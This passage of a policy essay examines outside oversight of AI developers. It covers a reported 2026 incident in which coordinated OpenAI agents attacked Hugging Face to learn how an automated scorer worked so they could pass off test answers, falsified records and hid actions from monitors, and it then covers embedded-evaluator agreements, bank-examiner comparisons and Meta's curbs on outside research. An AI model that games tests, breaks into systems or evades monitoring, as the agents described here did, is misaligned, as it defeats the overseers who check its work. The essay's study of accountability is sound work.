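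The outsiders contributed most of what the public learned about how the agents behaved as a group. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, credited them with the new details about the message board, including how many agents had used it and how many had joined the attack. They also told her that the usual press account, in which the agents were trying to steal the test answers, was wrong. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. OpenAI's summary also mentions this motive, but first describes agents looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident.

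The two accounts also differ in emphasis. OpenAI quoted several agents that had declined to take part and concluded that some ethical boundaries could remain active. Wijk and colleagues also found an agent that had refused, but they reported that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack took off quickly joined in. They searched for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

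However, OpenAI itself disclosed the most damaging facts about its conduct. An internal team had noticed an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, staff traced the activity to the same security test, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI also admitted that it had not monitored the agents' reasoning during these tests, and that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

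METR and Redwood had no permission to pursue any of this. They also said they had not checked OpenAI's report. CrowdStrike, a security company working with OpenAI on its response, helped to validate key findings. OpenAI's summary said that METR and Redwood had conducted an "independent investigation", and readers could easily have assumed that this included examining OpenAI's account of its own mistakes. The summary limited the phrase to "model alignment issues", but a reader would need to know the field to see how much that leaves out.

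OpenAI also announced extensive fixes. It paused one kind of training for its latest models, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and began requiring that its more capable models' reasoning be monitored whenever they used tools in training or tests. Responders to the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The emergency measures cannot have come from the outside investigation, because OpenAI had started them by 20 July. The investigation may have influenced later measures, but nobody outside OpenAI can say which.

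### The argument over independence

Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, made the main criticism in a letter to OpenAI, citing a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and supplied data on only one week (Blumenthal, 2026). The audit formally covered 18 days, but nearly all of the transcripts did come from the last seven. Some online commenters on the report went further and argued that OpenAI had controlled the scope, the time and the text and then taken credit for an independent investigation. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, said that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent. They wanted a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR.

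Wijk and colleagues had already answered much of this. They wrote that OpenAI had been very forthcoming, had shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still running, and had set an excellent precedent for independent investigations. Platformer pointed out that nobody had required OpenAI to disclose this much. If OpenAI had refused, its own report would probably have been the only one that summer, since the federal body that Arnold and Llerena wanted did not exist.

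Adan and colleagues' definition of independence helps to separate the two sides' claims. The investigators used their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and they corrected the popular explanation of the attack. They were less free to communicate their findings, because OpenAI could remove non-public information and because they hoped to be invited back. The precedent is therefore mixed. Another company would do something useful by copying the return visits and the raw transcripts, but it could get much the same headlines by copying only the dates, the question list and the right to redact.

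### Whether the pressure fell

OpenAI tried to use the outside report to answer a critic in Congress. In a letter published by his office, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, had demanded the agents' logs and called for hearings and a full investigation. OpenAI replied on 31 August by pointing to its earlier presentation, its own reports and the METR and Redwood assessment. Casar wrote back that the response was insufficient because OpenAI still had not released the logs.

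According to Platformer, the report had also revived public interest in the five-week-old incident. Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had been communicating for weeks. The outside investigators had known that agents used other channels, but had judged that these carried a small minority of the messages about the attack. They had no mandate to look for earlier or unrelated messages, so the discovery made the scope of their investigation look even narrower.

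On 9 September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who chairs a Homeland Security subcommittee, opened an investigation. He sent OpenAI 16 questions and a demand for documents, with a deadline of 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* recounts that he cited the outside report's findings on the scale and coordination of the attack as evidence of danger, and its limits, such as the lack of access to the main model, as a reason to demand more. He could cite those limits because the investigators had published the terms they worked under, which is why the exception to OpenAI's right to redact mattered.

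Hawley's most serious charge came from OpenAI's internal investigation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he was acting on its findings, and that he called it "reckless" not to have taken more drastic action once researchers knew what the agents were doing. The outside investigators could not have supported that charge, because they had not examined what OpenAI knew or when.

Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI on the same day and used the restrictions on the audit to argue for his own bill, which would make independent auditing mandatory. He also made the findings sound worse than they were. He wrote that agents had planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys to protect the wider effort, but in the part of the report he cited, agents gave up their own tasks mainly to collect information about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had also found that, where agents explained why they wanted to falsify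 records, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. A company that fears outside investigators may be worried that a senator will repeat the investigators' findings without their qualifications.

Blumenthal's letter also contains some evidence against co-optation. He noted that safety researchers were warning that technical changes in OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, could make similar investigations harder in future. OpenAI had relied on some of these researchers for the investigation, and they gave this warning in September despite having received access in August.

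METR's president, Chris Painter, testified before Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) argued that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that he then gave the senators the investigation's figures and told them that the attack was an offshoot of a more ambitious effort to cheat the test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined an invitation to appear. Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. A nonprofit had sued OpenAI in California the day before the hearing.

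Under Bovens's definition, a Senate subcommittee is a real forum, and it was questioning OpenAI using facts that METR had gathered on OpenAI's premises. Pressure on the company had clearly risen since July, but the outside report was only one cause. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed break-ins by their own agents, and two researchers had just warned publicly that OpenAI and Anthropic were developing AI recklessly. OpenAI now asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessments and incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). It may have been sincere, or it may have hoped to shape rules that it expected anyway.

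*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that several senators backed Painter's call for more public reporting of incidents, but that the White House and the industry still preferred voluntary commitments. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

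## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR began a joint pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February. In July, METR and Redwood negotiated access to OpenAI in a less orderly way, with the break-in already in the news. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each agreed to let evaluators work inside the company. The terms generally gave evaluators more freedom as the year went on, but the companies still decided whom to let in and what to show them.

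### The four-company pilot

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether the AI agents that developers use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring.

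METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then approved the non-public facts about itself that METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report on all four, which none of them had the right to approve. METR counted this as progress, because some earlier agreements had required it to submit its reports for approval.

A company could leave the pilot silently at any time before it approved its facts. The four named companies evidently stayed, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth joined and left. The option to leave also gave the companies that stayed some leverage. If a private report showed that a company's agents had evaded monitoring far more often than its staff believed, the company could ask METR to leave out the figure, and METR would know that refusing might mean losing everything else the company had shared.

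The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some details that supported its main claims were removed without any note. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

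Any careful author drops weak claims that are beside the point. Avoiding comparisons does the public more harm, because a customer choosing between two developers and a senator deciding which chief executive to summon both need to know which company did worse. A finding about the whole industry puts little pressure on any one company.

METR disclosed all of this itself and explained that its work relies on strong relationships with the companies. It stood by its conclusions but wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

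METR and Redwood accepted tighter terms for another pilot, at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher to test the company's system for monitoring its own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they worked under escort on devices that never left the premises. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose that it had done so.

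OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, though they had not verified the fixes. If the patches work, the pilot made OpenAI's systems safer. It did much less for accountability, since only OpenAI had the full report.

### Pledges, a letter and an accord

In a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) lists a desk, a badge, company laptops and direct contact with staff among the details. The evaluators would publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

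Amodei wanted these evaluators to check the company's conduct as well as its models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as writing that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the safety practices it claims to. His essay's other two steps were coordination between AI companies in democracies and negotiations with authoritarian governments. Infobae pointed out that admitting evaluators was the only step Anthropic promised to take alone, and that it is different from slowing AI development.

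Within days, Sam Altman endorsed the idea of giving evaluators employee-like access, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic then named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture also has a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest.

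In the open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators asked for editorial control and protection from retaliation. The letter had more than 200 signatures by October, including that of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that they also wanted companies to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as their own safety staff. With several groups inside, a company would find it harder to replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one, and readers could compare the groups' findings.

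On 29 September Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. As Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it, the companies promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
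3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the controls.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It also left the important details to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord did not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. A company could therefore satisfy the third layer with a six-month investigation or a week's visit, and the accord makes nobody responsible for deciding how much is enough.

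### The dispute over who controls the text

The companies and the evaluators were by then negotiating contracts, on terms less generous than the pledges. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as recently as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators as they worked and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at a competitor at the same time.

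Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, as was its standard practice, and not to approve the full text. It said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

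The confidential facts are often the ones that determine the risk. For example, a company's method of training a model is a trade secret and also the best evidence of whether the training encouraged the model to cheat. A contract seen by Reuters could bar an evaluator from publishing any confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in business, where a consultant has no duty to warn anyone but the client.

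Anthropic gave way first. According to one of Reuters's sources, its talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October, several days before Reuters published its story, so bad press about the negotiations cannot by itself explain the change. Amodei's pledge may have helped, because anyone could compare a draft contract with what he had written. On 14 October METR published its own proposal, which asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

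### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into tiers. Reuters explains that evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

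Six METR researchers now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Outside those limits, Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories defined beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

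These terms are much better than those of the four-company pilot, but a redaction right can still remove a great deal, as Anthropic's heavy redactions to the November assessment of research speed show. METR had begun that assessment before the October announcement, so it is a poor test of the new categories. Information about training methods and computing power will be a better test. METR needs it to judge how fast the company's models are improving, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic described information of this kind as commercially sensitive.

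SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication once the review is done. Restricting new evaluators at first is sensible, since Anthropic has to learn whether they can keep secrets. But SecureBio now has to impress the company it is reviewing. Anthropic could refuse to approve the text of a severe review, and could then deny SecureBio the extra access and freedom to publish.

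### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its agreements with METR and three others: Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a research nonprofit; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models as they work. The table compares the terms with Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Anthropic, top tier (METR) | OpenAI's four agreements |
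|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What the evaluator sees | What it needs for one narrow review | Most internal systems open to Anthropic's risk teams | Models, data and records agreed for each task, and some staff |
| Who may publish | SecureBio, if Anthropic approves | METR, without approval | The assessors, after OpenAI's redactions |
| What the company may remove | Anything, since it must approve the text | Information in narrow categories defined beforehand | Confidential information |
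| Main audience | Anthropic and the public | The public | The public, except for Goodfire, which works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The evaluators' funding is harder to compare. Neither company pays METR a fee, whereas Accenture is in the business of selling services. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who asked who would pay for the work and said that evaluators needed a viable business model. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay into a common pool, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A pool would stop a company from rewarding a friendly evaluator with fees, but the company could still reward it with access. Economists have measured the effects of rewarding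 friendly auditors with fees in pollution auditing.

OpenAI's assessors have different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. The blogger thezvi notes that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to a contractor than a monitor. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

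Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Six of its researchers will spend four months assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. They will test four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
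4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

OpenAI would like to be able to make these claims, and an outside test of them could embarrass it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold data for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo has promised to list the questions it could not assess.

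A further rule covers what employees tell Apollo. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring tool was off for two weeks in the spring, for example, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

This attestation rule has a reasonable purpose, since engineers misremember things and a company should not have to read rumours about itself in an official assessment. It also lets readers see when OpenAI refuses, which METR could not offer readers of its summer pilot. But OpenAI decides whether Apollo may use the easiest proof. Apollo could check the engineer's story in the monitoring logs, provided they cover models and dates it has agreed to examine. Otherwise, readers would learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something,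 and perhaps not much about what it was.

Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI selects them. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who thinks OpenAI is hiding a problem therefore could not discuss it in depth with Apollo without OpenAI knowing.

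### The distance from Altman's pledge

Critics compared this with the employee-like access that Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed in October and its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, said that Altman had overpromised and that the company wanted "to quietly walk back" his promise.

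thezvi pointed out a more basic gap. None of the four agreements asks anyone to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the purpose Amodei had put first. The agreement with METR was also narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. METR had wanted to analyse internal incidents as well. OpenAI had also kept its own conduct out of scope in the Hugging Face investigation.

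OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was giving "deep access" to its most sensitive tools and models. This is true of the models and training records, which outsiders had rarely seen before. thezvi was also glad that the assessments were happening, since nobody had forced OpenAI to arrange them, and thought they could work as a first step.

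ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord. OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord asks only for an independent evaluator, so four short assessments plausibly satisfy it, but they fall well short of what Altman had promised. The weak collective commitment thus gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI intended this.

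### Testing the comparison with bank examiners

Amodei's essay and Anthropic's October announcement both compared embedded evaluators to the resident examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Banks and regulators have decades of experience with this arrangement, so the comparison can be checked.

American banks cannot legally turn away federal examiners, including those stationed at the bank. Examiners of national banks may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the agencies that employ them can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives. Obstructing an examination can be a crime. METR, by contrast, sees only what Anthropic has agreed to show it, and if Anthropic ended the arrangement, no federal law would require it to restore METR's access.

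Banks also pay for much of their own supervision, but this creates less of the conflict of interest that critics see in AI evaluation, because the regulator sets the fee and a bank cannot withhold it after a harsh report or freely switch to a more lenient examiner. Banks may also want to hire their examiners, just as Anthropic offered a job to a METR co-author. Under a 2004 law, senior examiners who leave the government must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently examined, whereas METR has only its own policy on such offers.

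METR has one advantage over a bank examiner in that it can publish its findings. Examination reports are confidential, and a bank may not disclose its own supervisory rating. An examiner can work confidentially because her agency can punish the bank. METR has no such agency behind it and relies on publication, so redactions weaken its oversight more than secrecy weakens an examiner's.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that the comparison with banks works against Anthropic, because large banks get rotating teams and a long-established process, while METR has six people. Those six will have to read internal reviews, training records and incident reports while designing their own tests. Krell still prefers six people to none. But Anthropic's staff would know far better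 than METR which documents METR had not read.

Resident examiners with legal power have not always been strict, either. In 2009 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. Beim's report described a culture in which supervisors deferred to the banks, looked for consensus and were afraid to speak up. One employee reported seeing the capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. The internal report became public only in 2011.

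Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in October 2011, after Beim's criticism, as an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change that finding, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012 when she refused. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on in 2014. In one meeting, a senior supervisor called a Goldman transaction "legal but shady", yet his team raised it with the bank only gently.

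The New York Fed rejected her allegations and said it had fired her for her performance. A judge threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without a trial, so the case did not settle whose account was true. The recordings are better evidence than her firing because they show how supervisors spoke to a bank they saw every day. But they come from one team at one bank, so they cannot show how common such deference was.

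Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues (2014) measured leniency across many banks in *Inconsistent Regulators*. Federal and state examiners take turns examining certain American banks on a timetable the bank does not choose, so the economists could compare how each rated the same bank under the same rules. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks failed more often where state examiners were more lenient, which suggests that the leniency was a mistake and not just a different style.

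The economists linked the leniency to the weight that state regulators gave to local economic conditions and, to some extent, to their more limited resources. The data did not support the explanation that state examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks. Most of these banks were small enough for examiners to visit periodically, so the study does not measure how daily contact affects a resident team. But it suggests that good personal ethics are not enough, because an examiner's institution can make her lenient without anyone offering her anything. METR has an institutional interest in continued access, which by its own account has already affected its judgement calls.

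Some of the banks' safeguards would be easy to copy. Anthropic and METR could rotate the six researchers on a fixed schedule and agree to a waiting period before Anthropic could hire any of them. The evaluators' letter asks companies to admit several groups with equal access, which is the equivalent of the turn-taking that Agarwal and colleagues studied. If only one evaluator sees Anthropic's internal records, nobody can tell whether that evaluator is being lenient.

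### Whether voluntary review weakens the demand for law

Legislatures created bank examiners. AI companies have offered outsiders a milder version of that role before any American law required it, and this may reduce support for such a law.

Trump's response to the accord gives some support to this worry. CNBC reported that he praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would leave the companies alone. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". However, Trump already supported rapid AI development, so the accord may have given him a reason for a decision he had already made. The accord's text also leaves open turning its measures into law later.

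The best direct evidence on the general question comes from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) reports experiments with three groups that demand regulation: voters, activists and government officials. The researchers randomly varied what participants read about companies' voluntary efforts to reduce environmental harm, then measured support for stricter government rules. This let them attribute differences in support to the voluntary programmes.

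Fairly modest programmes reduced demand for tougher rules in all three groups. The effect on officials and activists is more troubling, since one might expect people who follow policy for a living not to be swayed by a small concession. The effects were strongest when every company in an industry took part. If this held for AI, the White House accord, which all the largest American developers signed, would weaken demand for a law more than anything Anthropic did alone.

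There are good reasons to doubt that the experimental result fully applies to AI developers. The participants gave opinions about environmental programmes, and were not legislators voting after months of lobbying and news coverage. A factory that voluntarily cuts its emissions also reduces the harm a little, whereas a developer that lets in an evaluator has only agreed to be examined. The evaluator's findings may then increase demand for a law. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal both used the outside report on OpenAI's agents in this way, an opportunity the participants did not have. The experiments most closely resemble the period just after a pledge, before anyone has published findings.

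Legislators also kept working after the pledges. In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law setting standards for independent verification organisations and another creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the most powerful developers. In Congress, the Frontier Act would make testing a federal requirement. California sued OpenAI in the same week as the company's November announcement, and the attorney general alleged some 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro. But all this followed a summer of alarming incidents, which may have outweighed any calming effect of the pledges.

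Anthropic has asked for laws that would let the government intervene in the release of dangerous systems. Amodei argued in September that companies should set voluntary standards in parallel with regulation, because legislation takes time. But the company also circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi judged the bill not clearly better than passing nothing. By December, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei was opposing broad federal pre-emption.

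A legal mandate would also have mixed effects on the evaluators' work. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to comply with a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes inside the company. But evaluators working under voluntary terms had told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both of the new laws, that they had to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". She argued that strong legal requirements could prevent testing for show. The two concerns are compatible, because a law could guarantee access and still let the company choose a cheap evaluator.

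In a Carnegie Endowment survey in the spring, about three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced AI models. The survey came before Amodei's essay, the accord and either company's announcement. Asking Californians the same question again would be a better guide to whether the pledges have weakened demand for a law than an experiment about environmental programmes.

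## Researchers and staff who lost access at Meta, X and OpenAI

A company that admits an embedded evaluator can also shut it out, which is why the evaluators' open letter asked for protection from retaliation. Embedded evaluation is too new to have produced many examples. Social media companies have a longer record, because researchers monitored them for years through accounts and data feeds that the companies controlled.

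Suppression should be easier to notice than co-optation, because it usually leaves someone with a grievance. But that person has to be free and willing to talk about it.

### Two browser extensions

In 2020 a team at New York University (NYU) released Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the political adverts its volunteers saw on Facebook. Facebook already had a public archive of adverts, the Ad Library, which the researchers could check against the extension's data. Ad Observer also recorded Facebook's explanation of why each user was seeing an advert, which is evidence of how advertisers target people. Laura Edelson, who led the work with Damon McCoy, told The Markup that about 16,000 people had installed the extension.

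Facebook, now called Meta, disabled the researchers' accounts on 3 August 2021. Clark (2021) wrote in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy* that the company acted because the extension evaded its detection systems and collected data about people who had neither installed it nor agreed to it. Facebook had objected before the launch, and in October 2020 it gave the researchers 45 days to stop. It also offered them another dataset on election adverts, which they declined. The company had some reason to be careful, because in 2019 it had agreed to pay $5 billion to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. That case followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic's app had harvested data on millions of users for a political consultancy.

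Clark also wrote that Facebook had acted in line with its privacy programme under the FTC's order. Two days after the shutdown, Samuel Levine, the acting head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, told Mark Zuckerberg that the order had not required it, as Facebook had by then acknowledged. Levine added that shielding targeted advertising from scrutiny ran counter to the agency's mission. On 6 August senators also wrote to Facebook with questions. Their letter, published by Senator Warner's office (2021), quotes Levine's point that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

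According to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook shuts down NYU academics’ research on ads, citing ‘data scraping’* (2021), the researchers said that Facebook cut off their access hours after Edelson told it they were studying disinformation about the 6 January attack on the US Capitol. Facebook had threatened action for months, so the study may not have been the cause, but the company had let the November deadline pass without cutting them off.

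Facebook's penalty for scraping went well beyond the offence, because it also cut the researchers off from data that Facebook itself published. Most of the team's data came from the Ad Library, which Edelson reached through her personal account because Facebook had no professional accounts for researchers. In her statement in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, NYU, Knight Institute Condemn Facebook's Effort to Squelch Independent Research*, she said that the team had also lost CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for tracking public posts, and that it had used this access to find systemic flaws in the Ad Library. The public therefore lost a check on whether the published data was complete. The FTC and the senators put Facebook under brief pressure, but neither could order it to restore the accounts.

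The second case became public only because of the first. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, had started studying Instagram, which Facebook also owns, in March 2020. About 1,500 volunteers installed an add-on that sent AlgorithmWatch the posts from their feeds. AlgorithmWatch concluded that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures showing their bodies in particular ways, and that politicians were likely to reach more people if they left text out of their posts. Facebook denied both findings and called the research flawed, without listing the flaws.

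In May 2021 Facebook asked AlgorithmWatch for a meeting about its Instagram project. Facebook said the project broke its ban on automated data collection, and also European privacy law, because the volunteers' feeds contained other people's pictures. AlgorithmWatch answered that its server deleted such data on arrival, which anyone could confirm from the published code. According to AlgorithmWatch, Facebook also said it would have to move to "more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the matter. Facebook told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it had never threatened to sue and had looked for ways to continue the project without violating users' privacy. AlgorithmWatch did not want to risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars. On 13 July it ended the project and deleted its data, which had been one of the few outside sources of evidence on how Instagram ranked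 posts.

Facebook did not have to close an account or file a lawsuit to make AlgorithmWatch give up. AlgorithmWatch published its story only after the NYU shutdown, and it suspected that other groups had given up without telling anyone. If so, suppression is more common than the known cases suggest, and it backfires less often, because a shutdown that nobody hears about cannot draw scrutiny.

### CrowdTangle and its replacement

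CrowdTangle showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta bought it in 2016 and made it free, and newsrooms, academics and American election officials came to rely on it. It also embarrassed Meta when journalists used it to publish lists of the most popular links on Facebook, which right-wing commentators often dominated. Meta objected that the lists counted reactions to posts, not how many people saw them. Edelson and McCoy's team found that posts from around 6 January had gone missing from the tool, according to NYU Tandon's *Thousands of Jan. 6 posts disappear from Facebook's transparency tool*.

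In March 2024 Meta announced that it would close CrowdTangle on 14 August. Meta said it wanted to concentrate on a newer tool, the Meta Content Library, which it said offered high-quality data. But the new tool is open only to academic and nonprofit researchers, which excludes most news outlets, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle*. Dozens of newsrooms and nonprofits asked Meta to keep CrowdTangle running until January 2025, after the American presidential election. Meta closed it on schedule, less than three months before the vote.

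It is hard to say how much worse CrowdTangle's replacement is. Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool* quotes an advocate who had heard from researchers that searches which used to return hundreds of results now returned fewer than 50. This evidence is anecdotal, and since August 2024 nobody outside Meta has been able to run the same search in both tools. *The Data Transparency Crisis*, by NetLab UFRJ, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, reports that approved researchers must work on closed virtual machines and cannot export their data, so a second team cannot simply recheck the first team's dataset.

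AlgorithmWatch's *Facebook’s gutting of CrowdTangle* had already grouped CrowdTangle with the NYU and Instagram projects and argued that Facebook stopped all of them once they began to reveal things it did not want public. Several cases at one company make this plausible, although Meta kept CrowdTangle running for three more years. The closure also partly resembled co-optation, because Meta replaced a tool that any newsroom could use with one whose users it approves, and it could cite the new tool as proof of its openness.

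In April 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against Meta, partly because the company was withdrawing CrowdTangle without an adequate replacement just before the European Parliament elections. Meta then set up public dashboards for those elections, but American journalists got no equivalent for the US elections in November.

### X and the Center for Countering Digital Hate

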